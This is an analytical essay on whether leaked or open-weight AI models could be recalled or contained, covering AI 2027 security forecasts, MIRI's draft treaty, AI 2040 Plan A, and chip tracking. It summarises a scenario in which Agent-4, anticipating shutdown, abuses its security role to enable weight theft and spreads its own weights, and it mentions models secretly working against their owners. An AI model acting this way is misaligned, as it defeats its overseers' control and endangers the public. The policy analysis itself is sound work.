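OpenBrain takes twelve months to get its weights from level 3 to level 5, with superhuman AI helping and the government treating the job as a top priority. Dean based this estimate partly on polls of people attending AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that even a government spending more than $100 billion could secure a whole frontier project to that level in under six months.

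In a second poll, in January 2025, ten respondents gave a 33 per cent chance that the US government, after discovering the theft of a very capable hacking model, would get security to level 5 within six months. Dean settled on twelve months. The respondents also gave a 41.5 per cent chance that a giant American computing cluster would meet level 5 before 2028. Dean raised that figure because everything moves faster in the scenario, and had the cluster reach level 5 at the end of 2027. The respondents therefore thought level 5 by the scenario's date was less likely than not. Their view fits better with the SL5 Task Force's aim, which is only to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

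The forecast for China has already proved wrong. Dean expected the government to start merging China's AI companies around mid-2026 into one project, whose weights would be at level 3 by December. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are still separate companies. Though the error hardly affects the contest between two states, it matters a great deal for small actors, because in the forecast the most important publishers of open models have stopped publishing.

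### Why China steals only once

Readers later asked why China never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4. One of the authors answered that another theft was quite plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The scenario leaves it out because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft much harder and slower, and because China, only two or three months behind by then, had less to gain from one.

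A researcher who commented on a draft thought China would probably have stolen at least the results of the later stages of training. He thought limits on outgoing data protect less as models get smaller and easier to compress. He also noted that the forecast leaves out distillation of what a model learns in those later stages. This omission is serious because OpenBrain sells public access to a smaller version of Agent-3 in the story.

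That exchange concerned a state with a strong project of its own. A small actor would gain far more from a stolen copy, but could not get past level 3. Its best hope would be a leak from DeepCent, which holds Agent-2 from February 2027. In Dean's account, three of the 400 DeepCent employees with privileged access are secretly working for the Americans in December 2026, and one of 300 still is in April 2027. These employees pass on research and have no reason to publish a model, but an organisation that can't keep out spies may also fail to keep out someone who would publish one. Nobody in the story leaks Agent-2, which is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans.

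### The public's models

Open-weight models appear once in the main story, in early 2026, when one matches OpenBrain's previous public model. The two endings mention the subject only once, when activists in the slowdown ending "talk about UBI and open source".

AI 2027 considers what terrorists could do with a copy of a model. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of Agent-3. An outside evaluator fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, restoring what OpenBrain had removed from its training, and it becomes alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The government thinks that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the weights stay on OpenBrain's servers and the model resists jailbreaks, so this does not happen. In the race ending, by the end of the year, people dismiss warnings about AI partly because the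 predicted AI-enabled bioweapons never appeared.

One reader objected that this account must be incomplete, because open models follow closed ones so closely. In the slowdown ending, by February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 can plan the creation of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models were a year behind, anyone could have that ability by February 2029, but the ending describes a prosperous and peaceful world. The reader added that a slowdown could make misuse more likely, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligence able to police misuse.

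Kokotajlo replied that the authors had discussed this only a little and that he wasn't confident. He thought a minor company might publish a model as capable as Agent-2 in 2028, though the obvious risks might stop it. By then, he said, superintelligent systems with access to American intelligence data would probably discover any terrorists using the model. Even if some mirror life got out, those systems would know how to stop it or keep people safe. He thought few groups want to build such weapons. He said the leader in the race ending would realistically attack terrorists and rival companies that posed a real threat, a detail the authors left out for lack of space.

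The reply holds only if the leader's defences arrive before the copies do. In the scenario, Agent-3-mini comes out in July 2027, and superintelligent systems transform the economy and the armed forces from about June 2028. If downloadable models still lag by four to seven months, as measured in 2026, the public could download a model as capable as Agent-3-mini between November 2027 and February 2028. Terrorists could then have the kind of model the government feared for four to seven months before most of the defences were in place.

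AI 2027 says the year's events could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower. If they ran five times faster, the defences would arrive within about two months, before any open copy. If they ran five times slower, the defences would take 55 months, and the exposed period would last about four years if the lag before an open copy stayed the same. The speed of progress therefore matters more to this reply than how well OpenBrain guards its weights. Whether anyone would publish such a model also matters more, and the White House framework of August 2026 leaves open releases unrestricted.

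### Scenarios with more than one leader

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes a case in which weights do get out. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. Its most capable model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and expects the company to shut it down. Agent-4 runs much of the company's security and uses that position to let the next Chinese theft succeed. In November 2027, after OpenBrain shuts it down, surviving copies post its weights on Hugging Face, GitHub, file-sharing networks and dozens of underground forums. American authorities remove the weights from the big platforms, but too late to contain them.

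The US government then threatens sanctions against countries that run Agent-4. It offers 15 per cent of America's AI computing power to governments that let inspectors check their large data centres for the model. More than a dozen countries refuse, including India, Brazil and Russia, because they would rather run a model themselves than depend on Washington. Agent-4 also helps hackers and criminals, and works with a few terrorist groups to make dangerous viruses.

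The crisis ends in a bargain in which Agent-4 and its Chinese ally get most of outer space and the governments agree to a treaty. For the first months, the governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5 per cent remains hidden. They also watch for secret laboratories, with surveillance that the AI Futures Project calls "stifling, but bearable".

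In the scenario, nobody recalls the weights. The bargain works because every copy of Agent-4 has the same goals and refuses work that would harm those goals, so one agreement with Agent-4 also covers the copies that criminals hold. The scenario vividly describes how quickly weights could spread, but its solution would not work for the models people can download today. A copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed does what its holder wants, and no single agreement could cover thousands of holders with different aims.

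The Centre for Future Generations has also written scenarios in which AI development is concentrated among a few actors. However, it warns that stolen models could leak onward, which is a reason to doubt that such an arrangement could last long.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats small actors as a central problem. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence between the great powers, keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", and national competitiveness. The deterrence would come from the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals can disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

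That threat does nothing against a small actor, who has no large data centre to bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and want developers to protect weights and build safeguards into their models. They argue that rival powers share an interest in this because terrorists threaten them all. Uranium is a far better comparison for chips than for weights. For models already in circulation, the strategy has to rely on chip controls, which do little against people who only want advice from a model.

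Deterrence could make leaks more likely. A state whose project has just been sabotaged might publish its best weights to deny its rival a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably answer that the state would also be arming terrorists who threaten it. That is a good reason not to publish, but a desperate government might do it anyway.

### The argument from the leader's advantage

The best defence of these scenarios accepts that some copies get out. It goes like this:

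1. The leader has far more computing power than all the holders of old copies together.
2. The leader's models are far better than the copies.
3. With both, the leader can find people who are preparing an attack, block the attack, or keep the damage small.

Therefore old copies do not threaten the settlement.

*AI 2027* applies this reasoning to cheating on a treaty. In the slowdown ending, America and China replace their chips with new ones that run only an AI bound to uphold their agreement. They don't need to find every old chip, because once most chips run the new AI, it can find hidden data centres. *AI 2027* expects both sides to hide a few, but a cluster with 5 per cent of the computing power does research only about 5 per cent as fast.

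This is convincing for a race to build better AI, where the actor with more computing power wins, but someone with an old copy usually wants only to use what the model can already do.

**Computing power.** Even in the slowdown ending, where the leader, OpenBrain, takes over its American competitors' computers, it has only 50 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Another 20 per cent is scattered around the United States in small clusters, or in uses too important to interrupt. The scenario's figures for China imply a world total of about 83 million H100-equivalents in August 2027, so the scattered part is about 17 million. At eight chips per copy, those could run about two million copies of a trillion-weight model.

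The leader's share is still a large advantage against attacks that need many AI agents. If a gang runs 10,000 hacking agents, the leader can run millions to find flaws and watch networks, though this defence depends on people installing the fixes. The leader's share doesn't help against someone who only wants advice on a pathogen.

**Better models.** In the story's August 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times as fast. A four-month-old copy would then be behind by about eight years of research at the ordinary pace (4 × 25 = 100 months), and a seven-month-old copy by nearly fifteen. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone a year behind during such an explosion would be irrelevant. He may be right about dangers that depend on relative capability, such as hacking and war, but the leader's progress doesn't reduce dangers that depend on absolute capability.

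The lead also depends on the leader continuing to race, and even a partial slowdown shrinks it. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces a model that speeds up research 70-fold with a safer one that speeds it up only 20-fold, and loses its lead over China for a time. The replacement is the right choice if the first model is secretly working against its owners, but it also shrinks the lead over everyone else.

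### When one success is enough

A defender who stops nearly every attack can still lose if one that gets through is catastrophic. Kokotajlo's concern depends mainly on how many would-be attackers there are. He said he would become much more concerned if someone showed him ten groups that want to build a super-virus and lack only the know-how.

Suppose the leader stops each plot with 99 per cent probability. With ten plots, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99^10). With ten a year for a decade, it is 63 per cent. If the leader stopped 99.9 per cent, those chances would fall to 1 and 9.5 per cent. So Kokotajlo is right that the number of groups matters, but anyone planning a settlement meant to last for generations also has to count groups that haven't formed yet.

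Such groups are rare, but they exist. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included scientists, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, so nobody died. Two years later the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. With better advice, its members might well have learned that they had the wrong anthrax strain.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leader doesn't have to stop every plot if it can limit the damage. He thinks an attacker with a dozen engineered diseases would be far from certain to win, because the AI 2027 scenario gives one side AI superpowers and leaves the other side's defences roughly as they are today. He concedes that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline, but argues that a world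 able to produce such an attacker would also have technology far beyond ours.

Buterin was writing about a superintelligent attacker, and his point is stronger when the attacker is a terrorist with an old copy of a model. In the story, factories make a million robots a month by mid-2028, so the leader might make and deliver vaccines far faster than any government could now. Before then, the defenders have superhuman designs but only ordinary factories to make them. The backlog of unfixed software flaws in 2026 is also discouraging.

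### Watching everybody

To find plots in advance, the leader has to watch many people. Electricity use and chip purchases can reveal a large cluster, but not a person asking one machine for advice. To catch that person, the authorities would have to monitor laboratory supplies, messages and perhaps private computers.

*AI 2027* accepts this. In its slowdown ending, the government in 2029 runs a superintelligent surveillance system "which some would call dystopian", though it is mostly used against real crime. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined an extreme version, in which everyone wears a device that constantly sends video and sound to be checked for signs of a dangerous experiment.

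AI makes surveillance cheaper, because a model can go through millions of recordings and pass on only the suspicious ones. False alarms would remain a problem. If a hundred people in a country of 300 million were plotting an attack, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 30,000 innocent people. Investigators could work through that many, especially with AI to help, but they would search the lives of 300 innocent people for every plotter.

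The system would also have to work abroad, since a government can search homes in its own country but a holder of the weights can live anywhere. In the slowdown ending, other countries eventually join a world government under obvious American control, which in principle solves the problem. But that happens around 2030, and Safer-3 could already plan mirror life in February 2028. The defence therefore seems to require either close cooperation among nearly all governments or one power able to override them.

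### Spreading capability to limit power

A power that can watch and outmatch everyone else could also rule them, and it might not be benevolent. For some people, this risk is the strongest reason to want capable models in many hands.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the superintelligence, and its members could plausibly either surrender their power or keep it for good. *AI 2027* suggests three precautions against a takeover, one of which is to share certain capabilities widely so that no faction has much better AI than everyone else. It also predicts that people with capable AI of their own could investigate who really runs their country, and that a committee bent on keeping power would restrict access to such AI.

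Buterin goes further and wants every individual to have an AI that runs on their own machine and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replies in the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Local copies wouldn't help if they had hidden goals too. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could evaluate an AI's loyalty than whether they could build a loyal one. In the AI Futures Project scenario, for example, the countries that run Agent-4 to escape American dominance are putting a hostile system in charge of their weapons.

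That reply has less force against today's open models, which are much weaker than Agent-4 and can be inspected and modified by outsiders. A bigger difficulty is that the argument from the leader's advantage also counts against Buterin. If the leader can easily outmatch anyone running an old copy, citizens with old copies can't do much to restrain it and protect democracy. If they can restrain it, terrorists with the same copies are probably a threat.

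Some ways of limiting power don't require publishing weights. In the slowdown ending, every member of the committee can read the others' conversations with the AI. This makes plotting harder but does nothing for people outside the committee. Governments could also guarantee that the public can use strong models on the developer's servers, but whoever controls the servers can withdraw that access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

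The dilemma is less severe for uses that need little computing power. An old model can read a government's budget, compare officials' statements with public records or explain a new law, and a ruler with a million times as many chips can't make those answers worse. But advice on a pathogen also needs little computing power, so no limit on chips can prevent it and still allow these uses. Filtering the training data might do both, because a model that never learned the dangerous biology can still read a budget. The choice between spreading AI and confining it may therefore matter less than which knowledge developers leave in the models they spread.

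## Scenarios in which states agree to limit AI

If governments agreed to stop or slow AI development together, nobody would need to stay far ahead of everyone else, but governments would still have to decide what to do about models that people had already downloaded or stolen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*.

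Both proposals work mainly through AI chips because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, governments can count computing power and one company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

### What MIRI's draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.

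Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would look for existing chips through supply records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones as factories made them. At monitored sites, inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

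The table shows how the chip limit supports the training limits. It assumes, as in the first section, that an H100 achieves a quarter of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval needed above this size | $22,000 | 29 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Banned above this size | $2.2 million | 7.9 years |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | Banned | $8.9 million | 32 years |
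| 10^26 FLOP | Banned | $222 million | 790 years |

A hidden cluster of 16 chips could pass the approval threshold within a month, but would take almost eight years to reach the threshold for the ban. Secretly training a model near today's frontier would require thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

The third part of the agreement restricts research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine the inspections. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Countries that did not join would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt any project heading for superintelligence.

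### Copies that already exist

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework's main gap is its focus on training. They write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. The draft agreement would bar signatories from training models that large, but people have already downloaded both, so small actors would still have them when it took effect. Much better open models have come out since these two.

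They could also run them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes 1,000 GB at one byte per weight, leaving 280 GB for working memory, so it fits on a cluster that the agreement allows anyone to own without monitoring. At half a byte per weight, the same cluster could hold a model of about 2.1 trillion weights.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would be too big for sixteen H100 chips. But an H100-equivalent is a measure of calculating speed, and whether a model fits depends on memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s have 2,256 GB, enough for K3 at half a byte per weight with working memory to spare. A $10,000 desktop that can run GLM-5.2 counts as well under one H100-equivalent. Negotiators could cap memory instead, but then they would be regulating a great many ordinary computers.

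The limits would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards either. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at $1,200, which would buy 600 chip-hours at $2 each, or about a day and a half on 16 H100s. That is roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the amount that needs approval. Larger improvements would take longer, and the further training that turned Llama 3.1 405B into Hermes 4 would take about eighteen months on 16 H100s. So the agreement would restrict the improvement of old copies much more than their use.

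A gang that wanted many AI agents could stay within the limit by spreading them across 50 clusters of 16 chips, each in a different place, because agents working on separate tasks don't need fast connections to one another. Together the clusters would have the 800 chips needed for the campaign of 10,000 agents described earlier. The chips would cost $25 million at 2025 prices. A coalition would probably notice such a buyer if it tracked chip sales, but would miss it if it only looked for large clusters.

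How much the copies already in circulation matter depends on the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent the loss of human control over AI, and they present reduced misuse as an added benefit. No model that people can download in December 2026 is a superintelligence, so the halt could achieve its main aim even if millions of people kept using old copies. But it would only limit how much worse misuse gets, because small actors would keep any models published or leaked before open releases stopped.

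### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on FLOP gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues point to the threefold yearly fall in computing needs mentioned earlier. Suppose that some ability costs 10^24 FLOP today. The time until it costs 10^22 is the t for which 3^t = 100:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, anyone could train a model with this ability in a month on one unmonitored cluster, without permission. The cost would have dropped from $2.2 million to $22,000.

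The limit on clusters would have to shrink at the same pace. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to one after about two and a half years (ln 16 ÷ ln 3). Eventually inspectors would have to watch consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed 7.2-fold. Another jump of that size would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the 4.2 years would become 17.5. Most of the agreement's durability therefore comes from the research restrictions, its least popular provision.

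Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce limits on AI research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Copies of capable models could weaken this argument. Under the assumptions given earlier, 16 H100s can run about 200 agents at once. If those agents could do useful AI research, their owner would have a research team with no human members who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. Scher and colleagues do say that a model able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on inference.

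The owner would still lack the chips to test ideas, since sixteen H100s running for a year supply only about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. In the online discussion of *Plan A*, one reader estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, a team of hidden agents would make slow progress. But it would need only one lucky discovery, because anyone could use a better method after its discoverer posted it.

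### Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their arrangement is much looser than MIRI's. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that still roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

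The plan keeps many developers near the frontier so no company or country can dominate the rest. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the chips the other has built under it.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes what developers would make public. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred version, "total research transparency", they would reveal nearly all of their code, methods and experiments, but keep back model weights, much of the training data and a few other details. Anyone could buy computing time inside a frontier research site and run experiments there. This is meant to let independent experts check the companies' claims about safety. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published by Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR supports the idea because people could learn which developments are dangerous and stop them.

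A research site could send out only about one megabyte of data per second. Developers and the public would bid for this capacity at auction, and everything sent out would also go into a public database. Copying a 10-terabyte model would take about 116 days, even if the thief won every auction. The thief would also have to disguise the stolen weights as research data that anyone could examine.

The weak point is probably the separate inference sites where most people would use the models, because these sites need full copies of the weights. They would release only verified answers from approved models, but a popular model would have to be at many sites, and each copy would need guarding.

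The AI Futures Project wants security strong enough to keep states from stealing model weights, but it also considers what would happen if that security failed. According to its supplement, leaked weights would greatly speed up secret projects and make misuse more likely, but neither is "necessarily fatal". The project thinks keeping the weights secure will probably be necessary once models match the best human experts at everything. Its plan therefore tolerates an early leak but depends on preventing later ones. This is a reasonable approach to loss of control, but it is less reassuring about biology, where help well short of the best experts' could be enough to cause serious harm.

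The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan as intrusive, partly because its ban on further advanced open-weight models would leave people no alternative to monitored computers. One of the plan's authors replied that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". The author was comparing the whole plan with the alternatives, and it may well still be better than them. But without the ban, small actors would get a better model every few months, and the plan's protection against misuse would depend almost entirely on defences. Even with the ban, they would keep the models published before it.

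### A better method that anyone can read

One reader of *Plan A* argued that controlling giant computing clusters might not be enough, because researchers who could still talk freely might publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to treat AI research as they have treated nuclear weapons and military radar, by restricting access to people with security clearances and making it a serious crime to pass the research on.

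The authors and other readers gave several answers:

- The plan does try to slow the discovery of new methods. Regulators steer developers towards progress through more chips, which inspectors can count.
- Openness reduces the incentive to look for new methods, because a company that finds one has to share it with its competitors.
- Secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.
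- If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could secretly use it, and neither could trust the other not to.

The last answer is a strong objection to the reader's alternative, but it doesn't show that the plan would survive such a discovery. The reader agreed that a secret method would probably also end in disaster, but valued secrecy for the delay it would bring. An author called the idea a more hardcore version of the plan and was open to it if there were enough political will.

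The second answer has since become somewhat less convincing. One commenter reports that Romeo Dean, who also wrote the security forecast for *AI 2027*, said on a podcast he was persuaded that publication can attract researchers as well as discourage companies. Dean concluded that the slowdown has to come mainly from regulation.

The AI Futures Project also expects methods to leak under every version of its plan. It very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of progress in methods would leak with total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure boundary but could come and go, 47 per cent would leak, mainly because they would take methods with them when they left. If they could not leave or communicate at all, 14 per cent would leak.

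For an example ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to produce, the next table shows how long it would be, at each of those shares, before outsiders could reproduce it with 10^22 FLOP. It assumes that a leak of 67 per cent, for instance, gives outsiders 67 per cent of each year's improvement on a logarithmic scale.

| Version | Share leaked | If methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
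|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 6 years | 17 years |
| Researchers inside a boundary, able to come and go | 47% | 9 years | 24 years |
| Researchers unable to leave | 14% | 30 years | 81 years |

Slowing research to 1.5-fold a year nearly triples the time in every row. Outsiders still gain the ability sooner under total transparency with slow research (17 years) than under complete secrecy with fast research (30 years). The AI Futures Project accepts this earlier spread because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

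Another reader raised the objection that matters most for existing copies, that total transparency assumes nobody can use newly published techniques to make old open-weight models dangerously capable. The gains from teaching Llama 3.1 405B to reason make that assumption doubtful. The one person who replied discussed the companies' incentives and took no position on this objection.

The leak estimates are about progress in general, so they don't settle the question. How much a new technique helps someone with an old copy depends on whether it works on a finished model and how much computing it needs. Someone with GLM-5.3 and a desktop would gain little from a new design for training from scratch but might gain a lot from a better way of fine-tuning, and regulators could choose to keep that kind of fine-tuning result private. Published methods, like published weights, can't be taken back. A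 third reader noted that openness can't be undone once a government has enacted it, and thought plans should be easy to amend.

The agreement might also end. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors gave the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year and 67 per cent of that progress leaked, outsiders would need about a fifteenth as much computing to train a given model after ten years. Even if governments destroyed the big data centres, as the plan intends, small actors would still have their old copies of the weights, their small clusters and ten years of published research.

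### Finding the chips

A copy of a model needs chips to run, so governments might in effect recall copies by finding the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The owners would then move the chips to sites that inspectors could visit.

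That would leave 1.5 per cent missing, or about three million of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029. At 15 chips per copy, the missing chips could run 200,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at once. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents falls far behind because the legal projects have hundreds of times as many chips. The same 500,000 chips would be enough for more than 30,000 small groups that only wanted to use a finished model.

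Old chips remain a problem even if new ones soon make up nearly all of the world's computing power. Some people argue that governments could then ignore the old chips, but Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They were writing about secret attempts to build superintelligence, but the point is even stronger for people running old models, who aren't competing with anyone.

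Another reader of *Plan A* suggested destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that equip them. The reader thought rebuilding would take ten to twenty years, while existing chips mostly wear out after about five years of use. An author replied that this might be as good as *Plan A* or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had many.

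Of these proposals, the idea comes closest to a real recall for small actors, but it would be slow. If half the missing chips failed every five years, three million would become about 190,000 after twenty years, still enough for more than 12,000 copies of the model. People could make their chips last longer by using them lightly, and the world would have to do without new advanced chips in the meantime.

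*Plan A* would leave consumer hardware uncontrolled. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that this is because a government would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers for a secret training project, and could not gather that many unnoticed. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might ration consumer chips through tradeable permits, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI. Redesigned chips could presumably still run a finished model, so someone with a downloaded copy and a good desktop could keep using it.

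### Controls inside the chip

Manufacturers could build controls into the chips themselves. A chip could prove roughly where it is by signing a message from a trusted server. If the server gets the reply within ten milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A government could also require chips to have a licence that expires, or to run only approved models, which would prevent them from running an uncontrolled copy.

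These controls depend on a secret key that the owner can't extract, but the TEE.fail researchers extracted such keys from protected processors with cheap equipment. The controls would also reach only new chips. Manufacturers can add some functions to older chips through firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline the update. They therefore want inspectors to have physical access at first, while the coalition develops controls that resist tampering.

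If a rule took effect in 2028, every chip sold before then could still run any model file. Controls of this kind would start to affect small actors only after some years, as the old chips failed, and only if nobody was selling uncontrolled chips by then. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects technical and political barriers to make some kinds of AI activity harder to verify, especially compliance with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Small computers in private homes would probably raise similar difficulties.

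### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors could also check which models people run. Under *Plan A*, the inference sites serve only approved models. People who wanted to run GLM-5.3 without its safeguards could not rent chips there and would have to use their own hardware. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology is one to two years away.

Controls on computing power would be quite effective at taking back the ability to run many copies of a leaked model at once. Today, someone running 10,000 hacking agents can rent the machines from almost any cloud company. If operators of monitored sites refused to run the model, and sales records revealed anyone who collected hundreds of chips, most criminals would be limited to a small cluster. These controls would have almost no effect on someone who only wants advice from the model.

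The two proposals differ greatly in how much the inspectors would see. MIRI's inspectors mainly need to know whether a chip is training a model or running one, which they might establish without reading anybody's conversations. That protects privacy but catches no misuse. Under *Plan A*, governments would have physical access to most of what people ask AI systems, in readable form, according to *Is it Actually a Deal?*

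*Plan A* does allow some private use through "zero-data-retention" services, whose operators delete people's questions and answers. The critical essay reports that the plan caps fully private services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million H100-equivalents could run services that are only probably private, and up to 100 billion could run services with no privacy.

One H100 in the server described earlier produces about 500 tokens a second. At that rate, the fully private chips would produce about 4.3 trillion tokens a day, or 540 tokens (about 400 words) for each of eight billion people. Better chips and models would let each person do more, but in this scenario people also depend on AI for nearly all their work.

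The author who replied to the essay argued that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how it works. The author was also willing to make a much larger share of inference private. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft similarly. They accept that governments could abuse powers to inspect data centres and track researchers, but think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more.

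A second critic raised a harder problem. Whoever can carry out *Plan A* can also do so without the privacy protections. Governments would find that version more useful, and the public would have little power to insist on the protections. The AI Futures Project answers that the plan at least creates conditions that favour resistance. The essay calls its privacy protections a hope and not a plan, which seems fair, since the deal has no penalty for a government that drops them.

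The burden would also fall on the wrong people. Monitoring covers everyone who uses the big data centres, including nearly all hospitals, companies and ordinary citizens. It misses people who run a private copy on a small machine, and terrorists have more reason than most to do that. Governments could close the gap by lowering the chip limit to a few chips and searching for violations, but that would take the surveillance into people's homes, which both papers try to avoid.

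### Acting before or after the first disaster

Neither agreement is likely to begin soon. Scher and colleagues think the political will does not exist yet, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages. If the stages took three years and allowed open releases, three more years of models would be in circulation when the full agreement began, probably including some that are dangerous merely to run. MIRI's draft would then need the controls on inference that it was designed to avoid.

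In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander, who is neutral about open-weight models, argues against campaigning for a ban now. He expects the models to be unsustainable in the long run, but thinks such a campaign would fail and use up safety advocates' political capital. He says most AI safety organisations have stayed quiet on the question, and those whose proposals would rule out open models treat this as a side effect. Because he thinks governments prepare badly for disasters but react to them very quickly, he expects the first serious hacking wave or biological attack to lead to a ban without anyone having to campaign for it.

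His case depends on early attacks being small. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median attack killed nobody. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments would act after the first small increase. The best counterargument, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points.

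Alexander's reasoning works if a ban removes the danger that provoked it, but a ban on open models would stop only later releases. Suppose that open models were good enough for a small biological attack in January 2028, that someone carried one out in July, and that governments banned open releases in October. Small actors would still have every model published before the ban, including some nine months more advanced than those that first made the attack possible, and would keep getting more out of them.

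Waiting may be acceptable for hacking, because defenders can fix the flaws that a fixed set of models can find. Alexander says a bad year of hacking would be expensive but survivable. For biology, waiting is reasonable only if models that can help with a small attack are still far from being able to help with a huge one, and nobody has measured how far they are.

Séb Krier, another critic of *Plan A*, objects to detailed advance plans in general. He notes that governments usually write strategies that keep their options open. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that other formats have much worse problems, such as letting authors avoid making any real claims about the future. For open weights, keeping options open favours caution about the most capable models, because a government can later allow a release it has delayed but can't take back weights that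 are already public.
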